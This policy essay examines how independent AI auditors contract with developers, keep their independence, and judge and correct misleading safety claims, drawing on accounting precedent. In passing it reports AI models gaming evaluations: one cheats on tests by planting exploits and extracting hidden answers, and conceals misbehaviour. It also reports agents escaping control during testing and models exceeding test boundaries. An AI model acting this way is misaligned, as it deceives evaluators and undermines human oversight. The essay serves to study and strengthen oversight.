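Arrangements for controlling the wording of findings range from full independence for the evaluator to a company veto. A survey that the Future of Life Institute sent to developers listed several possibilities. Evaluators may publish without the company's approval once the model is released, or only after the company has reviewed and perhaps redacted their report. The company may also commit in advance to reprinting an independently written report in full, or it may publish the report itself after its own review.

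The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 are close to the restrictive end. Testers needed written approval to publish anything, and OpenAI said it reviewed their work for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. Fact-checking often improves a report. But if an auditor finds that a developer's claim is false, the developer may well dispute the finding, and a right of approval lets it block publication.

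For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review would check only for confidential information and intellectual property (METR, 2026). METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Such an informal understanding is least dependable when the auditor wants to announce that the company has misled a regulator.

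Contracts can also prevent an auditor from revealing that information was removed from a public report. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to examine its monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that the company could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two groups could not independently disclose the redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The groups said they expected more transparency in future.

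Apollo's November terms are better on this point. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers this right essential to the agreement. Transluce accepted a tighter limit and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

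Developers and evaluators now agree, at least in public, that the auditor should control its conclusions. According to an opinion column in the Financial Express, Amodei wants evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI has called for editorial independence. Developers and evaluators have not settled who decides what is confidential. A developer that decides alone can remove the evidence for a finding and leave readers with an unsupported assertion. The column proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold, and that the published version still record the conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any material disagreement. This seems a sensible compromise, although the reviewer would have to work quickly when a regulator is about to act.

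The contract should include a separate clause giving the auditor the right to publish a correction. Under terms like those in the 2025 excerpts, a correction would need the developer's approval even if the developer had cleared the original report, because it is a new publication. The engagement may also be over by then. The contract could give the developer a few days to object to confidential details, after which the auditor may publish. The developer could also agree in the contract to let the auditor publish a short notice that readers should no longer rely on a named report. A developer has few legitimate grounds for refusing such a notice.

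Confidentiality clauses need exceptions as well. OpenAI's excerpts treat the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years for information that is not a trade secret, which is too late for most corrections. It also permits disclosures required by law or court order, provided the recipient tries to limit what becomes public and lets the other party take part in the proceedings.

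This exception would apply if a statute required the auditor to warn a regulator, but not if the auditor chose to. A legislature could therefore override many existing contracts without rewriting them. Without such a statute, an auditor has to negotiate an express exception. The contract could limit it to a named agency and to material misstatements, and could require the auditor to raise the problem with the developer first. It should leave the decision to the auditor, because a developer accused of misleading a regulator has a reason to call the misstatement immaterial.

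### Pay and the ability to resign

A fee that depends on a favourable result would defeat the purpose of an audit, and OpenAI states that it never pays on that basis. It offers all its outside assessors money or credits for using its models, and some decline. Anthropic, the company being assessed, pays Faculty directly.

The timing of payment can also discourage an auditor from resigning. If the developer owes the fee only when it receives the final report, an auditor that resigns shortly before the end loses the whole fee, and a small firm may decide to finish the job and keep quiet. The contract could have the developer pay monthly, or place the money with a third party at the start. It could also guarantee the full fee if the auditor resigns because the developer obstructed its work or refused to correct a material misstatement. Guaranteeing the full fee after any resignation would go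 too far, since an auditor could then abandon the work and still collect the money. OpenAI's published excerpts do not cover payment after resignation.

METR avoids this problem by not depending on the fees. It did not accept payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face review. In August 2026, it announced funding commitments of about \$71 million over six months, compared with contributions of \$13.6 million in all of 2024. Other auditors have investors or staff who rely on client income. METR still needs developers to give it access.

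### Threats to independence

Even a good contract covers only one engagement, and an auditor usually wants another. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member, has heard from evaluators that they must be careful, and she asks what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts. Her account is second-hand and does not show that anyone has suppressed a finding, but the incentive is real. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor faces the question "Is my business going to dry up?" after an unfavourable report.

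Developer-paid fees add to this pressure. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, worries that evaluators who depend on large labs for revenue will start approving whatever they see. Fathom promotes government licensing of auditors, so it has a stake in the argument. Ownership can also be a problem. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than \$5 billion, although Goodfire turned it down. Most founders of an auditing firm would probably find it hard to ignore the possibility that a client might buy them out for a large sum.

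People also move between auditors and developers. An auditor who hopes for a job at a developer may be lenient, and one who has just left a developer may be judging decisions that they or their friends made. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team under some of the November agreements. The company may need this power for security reasons, but could use it to keep out a critic.

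Finally, an auditor may have to judge its own work. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. It attributed the incidents to the test configurations and controls combined with the models' growing capabilities. If a tester had built a faulty test environment and then had to assess the developer's report of the incident, it would have a reason to blame the model and say little about its own controls. A different auditor should do that assessment.

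Research partnerships create a milder version of the problem. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on stress-testing the company's training methods against scheming, and it is now assessing whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their controls. Apollo should disclose the connection, although this is not a clear case of self-review because testing a method is different from designing it. In The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski, who co-founded an AI assurance company, claim that Illinois forbids auditors from having research relationships with the developers they examine. By their own description, however, the law bars a shared financial interest, which an unpaid research collaboration would not necessarily create.

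### The warning from credit ratings

Critics of developer-paid audits often cite the credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a bond is to be repaid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers paid for these grades and could effectively shop for the one they wanted, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio. The agencies gave top grades to many securities built from risky home loans. When borrowers stopped paying, the agencies downgraded many of those securities, but investors had already bought them, relying on the original grades.

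The rating agencies could always correct a rating publicly by downgrading it. But an early downgrade would have upset a paying client and exposed the agency's own mistake. An AI auditor with a contractual right to correct its report could have the same reasons to delay.

Bond sellers needed ratings to reach many investors, so they had to hire a rating agency. Most AI developers can still release a model without an audit, and a developer that dislikes its auditor may stop hiring auditors. In this respect, AI auditors are in a weaker position than rating agencies were. But some AI auditors refuse the developer's money, which the big rating agencies did not do.

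### Comparing the remedies

Reformers have proposed four main remedies, and each addresses different threats.

| Remedy | Fear of losing access | Developer-paid fees | Revolving jobs | Judging one's own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Partly: losing access need not mean losing income | Yes | No | No |
| Assignment by a third party | Yes, if the developer must accept the auditor | Partly: the developer may pay but cannot choose whom | No | Yes, if the assigning body checks past work |
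| Cooling-off periods | No | No | Yes | Partly: they exclude people who recently built what they would audit |
| Several evaluators at once | Partly: others may expose one evaluator's silence | No | No | Partly: one group can review another's work |

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators. Anthropic also thinks long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, although it is paying Faculty itself because it considers the work urgent. The auditors' independence would still depend largely on who controls the fund. If developers can stop contributing at any time, they still have influence over the auditors as a group, even if no single company can cut off a particular critic's funding.

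Having a third party assign auditors would do the most to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. California's advisers have suggested that the state consider this, and researchers tested it, together with paying auditors from a central pool, in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. However, the assigning body would need the authority to send an auditor into an unwilling company, which in practice probably requires legislation. It would also need enough qualified auditors to choose from, and METR, one of the best-known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

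The same shortage complicates cooling-off periods, which Brundage and colleagues recommend both for people who leave a developer to become auditors and for auditors who join a developer. A long ban would keep out many of the people who understand frontier models best. A narrower rule could let former employees work as auditors but bar them from auditing their old company for a fixed time. Brundage and colleagues also recommend requiring disclosure of financial relationships and standardizing terms of engagement, so that a developer cannot look for the auditor willing to sign the weakest contract.

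Employing several evaluators at once is easier, and OpenAI already does it. But a second evaluator can reveal that the first stayed silent about a problem only if both examine the same claim. OpenAI's four evaluators mostly work on separate questions, for different lengths of time and under different terms. Only METR and Apollo appear to overlap much, since both have access to OpenAI's largest training run. Giving more groups the same deep access would increase the risk of secrets reaching competitors, which already worries AI companies. A developer could limit that risk by having two groups check only the claims it plans to send to a regulator.

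## Deciding whether a safety claim is misleading

An auditor that comes across a doubtful claim has to decide whether the claim really is misleading, and it can do harm by getting this wrong in either direction. A mistaken accusation hurts an honest developer, while silence may leave a regulator relying on a false picture. Five questions, taken in order, give the auditor a decision that it can defend:

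1. What would the claim lead a regulator to believe?
2. What does the auditor's evidence show?
3. Is the difference material?
4. How sure is the auditor?
5. Was the statement honest when the developer made it, and has it gone stale since?

It helps to start with what the regulator would believe from the claim, because an auditor that starts with the wording may stop once it finds that every word is true, even if the claim is misleading.

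### An invented case: "98% of dangerous requests"

In an invented case, a developer's frontier AI framework requires its safeguards to block at least 95% of dangerous requests. The developer tells a state agency that an outside evaluator found that its safeguards block 98% of dangerous requests. The evaluator had run two tests, one using single requests and the other using conversations that worked towards the dangerous answer over many messages.

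| Test | Blocked | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 490 of 500 | 98% | about 96–99% |
| Extended conversations | 140 of 200 | 70% | about 63–76% |
| Both, pooled | 630 of 700 | 90% | about 88–92% |

The interval gives a rough range for the true rate, allowing for the luck of which requests the evaluator happened to try.

**What the agency would believe.** The developer's sentence is literally true, since the evaluator sent dangerous requests and the safeguards blocked 98% of them. But an official who had not seen the evaluator's report would assume that "dangerous requests" covered the usual ways of asking for dangerous help. The official would conclude that about one attempt in 50 succeeds and that the developer comfortably meets its own standard. The auditor should read the whole filing before settling on this interpretation, because the agency would not be misled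 if the next paragraph gave the 70% figure.

Three in ten of the extended conversations got past the safeguards, which is 15 times the failure rate the agency has in mind.

The difference between the omitted and reported results is material if it could change what the agency does. The omitted result is far below the 95% requirement, and the reported one is above it. An agency that knew both might ask the developer to fix the safeguards, or question whether it had followed its framework. If the safeguards had blocked 97% of the conversations in the omitted test, the developer would still have left out a test, but the agency would probably have done nothing differently.

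A threshold makes materiality easier to judge, but an omission can be material without one. For requests about biological weapons, an official might care a great deal whether safeguards block 99.9% or 96%, although both figures are above 95%. The inaccurate sentence about Anthropic's employee survey is harder to judge, because the report's conclusion held despite the error. The error might not have mattered to a regulator deciding only whether to accept that conclusion, but it probably would have mattered to one deciding whether to ask for more evidence.

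**How sure the auditor is.** Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, because even the top of the interval for conversations is 19 percentage points below the requirement. The auditor could still be wrong if it marked harmless answers as dangerous, or if the framework defines its 95% standard for single requests only. In the second case, the developer could fairly claim to comply, but its sentence would still give the agency too high an opinion of the safeguards. The auditor can check both points by reviewing a sample of the conversations and reading the framework.

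**Whether the statement is out of date.** Suppose the evaluator ran the conversations a month after the developer wrote to the agency. The developer's statement was honest when written, so the auditor has no reason to doubt the developer's good faith. The agency is still mistaken, though, and needs the correction just as much. The developer may also have repaired the safeguards after the test. The 70% figure would then describe an old version, and the auditor would have to test the new one before telling anyone that the safeguards fail.

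Pooling the two tests would not make the developer's sentence accurate, because the pooled rate is 90%, below both the 98% that the developer reported and the 95% that its framework requires. The pooled rate is also nearly meaningless, since it depends on how many tests of each kind the evaluator chose to run. If the evaluator had sent 5,000 single requests instead of 500 and every rate had stayed the same, the pooled rate would have been about 97%, and the developer would seem to pass with the same safeguards. Pooling also counts a long conversation and a single message as one attempt each. Most importantly, a person who wants dangerous help can choose the method that works better, against which the safeguards block 70% of attempts.

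The developer could make the claim accurate with only a few more words, by writing that the evaluator found its safeguards blocked 98% of single dangerous requests and 70% of extended conversations.

### How much the auditor must know

A rule must also specify how much an auditor has to know before the duty to correct or withdraw begins. The main options are actual knowledge that a claim is misleading, reason to believe that it is, and a duty to look for misleading claims.

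Under an actual-knowledge rule, the auditor has to act only once it knows that a claim is misleading. This is the easiest rule to follow, and it protects developers from accusations based on a hunch. However, it gives auditors a reason not to find out. The evaluator in the invented case could avoid the duty by never asking what the developer had told the agency, even though it could spot the problem in seconds by comparing the sentence with its own results. A regulator would also struggle to prove later what the evaluator had known.

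Under a reason-to-believe rule, the duty begins when the facts an auditor has would make a reasonable auditor think the claim is misleading. An evaluator that saw the 98% figure in a press release could no longer ignore it. However, this rule would also produce more false alarms. AI evaluators have few settled norms for what a reasonable auditor would conclude from, say, a disputed test of a model's autonomy, so a cautious auditor may report every doubt it has. Officials would then find it harder to pick out the serious warnings, and developers might respond by showing auditors less.

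A duty to look requires the auditor to search for misleading claims. It would catch the most of them, but it would take the most time and access. The researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face incident were already short of time and could hardly have checked everything OpenAI was telling governments too. A broad duty to look would also turn an evaluator hired to test one model into a compliance auditor, and small nonprofits might decline the work.

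A mixed rule seems better than any of these alone. The auditor would have to check statements that cite its own work, provided that the developer is required to show it those statements. In other cases, it would have to act when it has reason to believe that a claim is misleading. Checking a few sentences against its own report would take an auditor perhaps an hour. The rule could also require more certainty for more drastic steps. A reasonable suspicion is enough to justify questioning the developer, but an auditor should be close to certain before it publicly declares a claim false.

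### Selective results: one evaluation with three answers

Developers can mislead by quoting one accurate result and leaving out others. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the choice of result can matter. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

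GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. On some tasks it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests METR would use to grade it, and on another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR therefore had to decide how to count the attempts where it caught the model cheating, and it published the result for each way of counting them.

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
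|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None stated; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Suppose OpenAI had told a regulator only that METR measured a time horizon of 11.3 hours. (There is no sign that it did.) The statement would be true and would follow METR's standard method. The regulator would probably conclude that the new model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, which is where Transformer places that figure. It would not learn that the estimate could be several times higher. Nor would it learn that METR had caught this model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup, which is arguably more relevant to safety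 than the number.

A critic of OpenAI could mislead in the other direction by quoting only the 270 hours, which is nearly seven working weeks. METR believed the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and did not think it had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework.

Leaving out the uncertainty is sometimes less serious. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, so a regulator given only the central figure would have a fair idea of the result. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, the top of the interval was nearly 900 times the bottom. A regulator given a single number from that interval would learn almost nothing, and the accurate summary is that METR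 could not measure the model reliably.

### How ARC Prize qualified OpenAI's score

In September 2026, the evaluator ARC Prize publicly qualified a claim by OpenAI without accusing the company of anything. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI agent must work out the rules and the goal by itself. OpenAI had claimed in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement for the model, that Astra "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%.

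ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra: 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness and 62.7% with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to choose which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter lets a model use memory features built by its developer. Astra's memory features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

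OpenAI has a reasonable case for the higher score. It explains in a footnote to its announcement that its harness changes two settings to better match real-world use, and that the changes do not specifically target this benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already argued for these settings, using the example of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

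The comparison with other models is harder to defend. OpenAI's results table puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as its predecessor, but the published scores suggest almost 13 times. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison without mentioning the harnesses. That admission is useful to an auditor assessing what a claim leads people to believe, because it shows how professional readers understood the table.

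Either score could mislead a regulator, depending on what the regulator wants to know. A regulator judging how fast models are improving needs scores from the same harness. The 99.9% score might be more useful for judging what Astra can do for a customer with all of OpenAI's tools, and a developer that quoted only 62.7% would understate that ability. ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, but the same problem arises in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a developer could make a model look safer by reporting the result from the weaker setup.

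ARC Prize explained what each harness measures, called the Standard one the "apples-to-apples" comparison, and promised to put both scores on its leaderboard with clear labels. It praised Astra's results as a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). ARC Prize could do this easily because it owns the benchmark and was publishing its own results. An evaluator working under a confidentiality agreement might have needed the developer's permission to publish the lower score.

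### A different version of the model

A test result may be accurate for one version of a model and wrong for another, though the differences are often small. OpenAI notes in the Astra announcement that it ran its evaluations in a research environment or through its API, where the model's output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because the instructions and tools are different. A regulator would seldom change a decision over such a difference, and OpenAI disclosed it.

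Whether the safeguards are on makes a much bigger difference. According to OpenAI, expert testers found that Astra without its production safeguards could attack hardened web browsers through previously unknown vulnerabilities. The version released to customers refuses even to write a proof-of-concept exploit. If a developer told a regulator that testers saw the model refuse such requests, the regulator might conclude that the model lacks the skill. The mistake would matter as soon as someone got around the safeguards or stole the model.

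The auditor has to check that the model version in the claim matches the version in its own records. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to both the final model and a version it calls "railfree", presumably one without the usual guardrails. A developer that quoted a METR finding would have to make clear which version the finding was about. Honest claims also commonly become outdated because the model version has changed.

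### Hidden limits on access or time

Evaluators often attach conditions to their findings, and a developer can mislead by quoting a finding without its conditions. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had some fairly obvious bad tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR called OpenAI's noticing and reporting of these tendencies "a reassuring sign", since OpenAI would probably notice worse ones too.

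METR immediately qualified this, writing that a future model that showed far fewer faults might have learned to hide them, and that ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems. A developer that told a regulator only that METR found its monitoring reassuring would present a tentative judgement about one model as general approval of its monitoring.

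A safety claim can also mislead by omitting limits on the investigators' time. "Outside experts investigated the incident" gives a different impression from "three researchers investigated the incident during six days on site". Omitting the time limit is not always misleading, because six days may be plenty for a narrow question. An auditor should object when knowing the limit would change how much weight a regulator puts on the result.

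### Implied endorsement

Naming an evaluator can suggest that it approves of the model or vouches for the company. OpenAI's right to block some conclusions is one reason not to treat METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight. Another is that METR could not get a reliable time horizon, so it based its view of the model's capabilities partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If OpenAI told a regulator that METR had independently confirmed those scores, it would be presenting its own evidence as METR's.

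The Astra announcement contains a milder example. OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels and was the best model ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize reported the same efficiency figure in its own post, but added that it came from the Provider Adapter harness. Readers who saw only the quotation might have thought that ARC Prize endorsed the 99.9% as the standard result. A regulator could easily have found the context because ARC Prize published its fuller account.

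### The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI

So far, watchdogs and state governments, not auditors, have accused frontier developers of making misleading safety claims. In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The law requires large developers to follow their frameworks and penalises materially false statements about compliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

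OpenAI had classified the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the first it had classified that way. Its framework includes special safeguards for that level, intended to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

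OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. It argued that the framework requires the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). The company's tests and its internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card released with the model. It also acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

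Critics rejected this reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was unambiguous. The bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion, according to the newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work, so it was hard to be sure the new one lacked autonomy. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

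In this dispute, an auditor should consider whether OpenAI broke its framework separately from whether it misled anyone about what it had done. The first question depends on what the framework means and how autonomous the model was. A company can be honest about breaking a commitment, and it can mislead people about its conduct even if it kept the commitment.

The system card might mislead an official who read only its introduction about which safeguards were running, but it would not mislead a careful reader of the whole document. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating the associated safeguards", which an official would probably take to mean every safeguard that the framework attaches to the High level. But the next sentences describe protections against people who misuse the model, and according to the newsletter article, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that its measures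 might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

An auditor inside OpenAI could have found out with near certainty which safeguards were active. It would have been much less sure about the model's autonomy, because OpenAI itself had no definitive way to measure it. A sensible auditor would have asked OpenAI to make the introduction more specific, and would have been more hesitant to accuse the company of breaking the law.

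### The Florida and California lawsuits

Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The state accuses the company of hiding serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). One of the lawsuit's ten counts is fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, 2026). The case is mostly about harm to consumers, including children, and has little to do with catastrophic risk. Other states have brought similar suits, and OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

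California's lawsuit of 16 November is closer to frontier auditors' work because it concerns how OpenAI tests its models. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping before the attack on Hugging Face (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). News reports describe claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, and do not mention SB 53.

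OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the incident and to its stronger safeguards. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and still has to prove its case.

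An auditor with access to OpenAI's monitoring records could have tested the assurance of constant oversight fairly directly. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, after the attack, the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. An auditor that knew this beforehand would have had good reason to call the assurance misleading, and also material, because officials might otherwise have asked for better monitoring before the next test. The auditor would also have had to check when OpenAI gave the assurance, because oversight that was adequate for earlier, weaker agents may have later lapsed or fallen behind.

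The number of incidents is harder to assess. NPR reports that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. The two counts may not measure the same thing, even though the gap looks damaging. The larger one could include brief escapes that did no harm, or incidents that OpenAI found only after its earlier disclosures. Before calling the public account misleading, an auditor would have to compare the definitions and dates used for each count, and ask whether readers would have taken the smaller number for the total.

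## Correcting or retracting the auditor's own report

The duty of American accountants to correct their own reports goes back to a lawsuit over a transport company, Yale Express System. According to the investors who sued, the accounting firm Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co. certified Yale's 1963 accounts in March 1964 and then took on a second job, studying the company's income and expenses. During that work, the firm discovered that the certified figures were substantially false. It did not tell the stock exchanges, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or the public until May 1965.

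### The case against Yale's accountants

In *Fischer v. Kletz* (1967), a federal district court in New York refused to dismiss the investors' claim against Peat Marwick. The firm argued that its duty to the public ended when it certified the accounts, and that it could not be liable because it gained nothing from its silence. Judge Tyler applied a common-law rule that someone who has made a statement must correct it if it becomes false and they know others are relying on it.

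In one of Tyler's precedents, the seller of a brewery described its output and profits favourably to a buyer in January 1891. Business then declined, but the seller did not tell the buyer before they signed the contract in April. The seller's statement became false because conditions changed, whereas Yale's accounts had been false from the start. Tyler did not think this difference was crucial, because the person relying on the statement suffers the same harm either way. Test results for AI models can also be wrong from the start or become wrong later.

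Peat Marwick had learned of the error while working as Yale's consultant, a role in which it would normally have owed its main obligations to Yale. Tyler did not treat this as a reason to dismiss the claim. An AI evaluator that tests a model and later advises its developer could be in a similar position.

The investors also complained about Yale's interim reports for 1964, which Peat Marwick had never audited or certified. Tyler found "absolutely no basis in law" for a duty to disclose, even if the accountants knew the figures were false. He left open only whether they had actively helped Yale mislead investors by recommending that it publish its own figures. On this reasoning, an evaluator would have to correct its own published test result, but could stay silent about a developer's false account of an incident the evaluator had never examined.

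The decision is a limited precedent. Tyler assumed for the sake of argument that the investors' allegations were true, and he did not find Peat Marwick liable. He also listed questions he could not yet answer, such as how long the duty lasts, whom the accountant must tell, and whether the duty covers information from an outside source. Some later courts relied on *Fischer v. Kletz*, but at least one found that its conclusions did not apply to the case before it.

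The accounting profession answered most of Tyler's questions in its own rule, now numbered AS 2905 by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress established to oversee audits of public companies. O'Reilly's *AU 561*, a guide for practitioners, traces the rule to Statement on Auditing Procedure 41, and PCAOB's *AU Section 561* (1972) says the codified version was issued in November 1972.

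### The accountants' rule, step by step

PCAOB's *AS 2905* applies when an auditor has already issued its report and then learns something that it would have investigated during the audit. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The auditor finds out, as soon as practicable, whether the information is reliable and whether the facts existed on the date of its report. It discusses the matter with the client and asks for cooperation.
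2. It considers whether it would have written a different report if it had known.
3. It considers whether people are still relying on the accounts, or are likely to, and would think the information important. The time since publication matters here.
4. If the answers are all yes, the auditor advises the client to inform those people. The client normally issues revised accounts with a new audit report, or makes the correction in its next accounts if these are about to appear. If the investigation will take a long time, the client announces in the meantime that nobody should rely on the old accounts and report.
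5. The auditor satisfies itself that the client has done this. If the client refuses, the auditor tells every member of the board, and warns them that it will act to prevent further reliance on its report.
6. Unless its lawyer recommends otherwise, the auditor then notifies the client that the report must no longer accompany the accounts. It also notifies the regulators, and everyone it knows to be relying on the accounts, that they should no longer rely on the report.

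An auditor rarely knows who a company's investors are, so the only practical way to reach them is usually to notify the regulator and ask it to take whatever steps are needed to inform them. This notice concerns the auditor's own report and is separate from accountants' statutory duty to report a client's illegal acts.

The notice should be precise and factual, explain how the new information would have changed the report, and avoid comments on anyone's conduct or motives. If the client has blocked the investigation, the auditor can leave out the details and say that it has received information the client would not help substantiate, and that if the information is true, nobody should rely on the report. The auditor may do this only if it believes the accounts are likely to be misleading.

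Financial auditors do not have to keep checking the accounts after they sign their report. But PCAOB's *AI 22* ("AI" here stands for "auditing interpretation") requires an auditor that has resigned or been dismissed to investigate new information about its old report.

Accountants also have a financial reason to follow the rule, because outsiders who relied on a report may sue. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Responding to subsequent discovery of fact*, third parties brought about a quarter of the audit claims in one large insurance programme for accounting firms. It is uncertain whether anyone could sue an AI evaluator on the same basis. A regulator that relied on a wrong test result would usually have no investment losses to claim.

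### Applying the rule to AI evaluations

An AI auditor could adopt much of this procedure unchanged. It would have no duty to keep testing a model after the engagement, since few auditors could afford to, but it could not ignore evidence that reached it. If the developer cited the report in its current system card, the auditor could also tell fairly easily whether people still relied on it.

Accountants let the client make the correction because the accounts belong to the client and only the client can revise them. An AI evaluator's test results are its own, so it can correct a mistake in them once the developer has had a few days to check the correction notice for confidential details. If the mistake came from information the developer supplied, the evaluator may first need the right information from the developer.

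An AI audit report may contain a dozen separate findings, while a financial audit usually leads to one opinion on the accounts. Retracting the whole report over one bad test would discard sound results, so the evaluator should normally retract only the finding based on that test and anything that depended on it.

The evaluator may not know who has its report, so the audit contract could require the developer to keep a list of the officials and customers who received it and to send them any correction.

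Timing is harder to adapt. "As soon as practicable" is a loose deadline even for accounts that stay current for a year. A regulator might have only a few weeks to consider a new model, and a careful investigation could take longer. The evaluator should therefore publish an interim warning if it has good evidence of a serious error, as a company does when it expects a long investigation of its accounts.

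### When the auditor's own work was faulty

The new information may be about the audit itself. Suppose an evaluator discovers that its grading program counted some dangerous answers as refusals. The developer has done nothing wrong, and all anyone has learned about the model is that the published figure is unreliable.

Accountants have a separate rule for faulty work, PCAOB's *AS 2901*, and a new version takes effect on 15 December 2026. Under the rule, an auditor that did not gather enough evidence for its opinion should gather more. If it cannot, it must follow steps four to six above to prevent further reliance on the report. The rule applies unless it is probable that nobody relies on the report, and a report in a company's latest required SEC filing normally counts as relied on.

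The same rule would suit AI evaluators, who can often regrade saved transcripts or rerun a test. Sometimes they can do neither, because their access has ended or the developer has retired the model. They would then have to retract the finding, even if it might be right.

A fault in a grading program may also affect other reports. Under amendments that PCAOB (2026) adopted in September, an accounting firm that finds a deficiency in one audit must look for similar ones elsewhere only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to an overall conclusion that is wrong or lacks enough evidence. The SEC has since approved the amendments (Prickett, 2026). This limit is sensible for AI evaluators too. An evaluator that finds a broken grading program has reason to recheck every report that used it, but need not reopen other reports because one misspelled a model's name.

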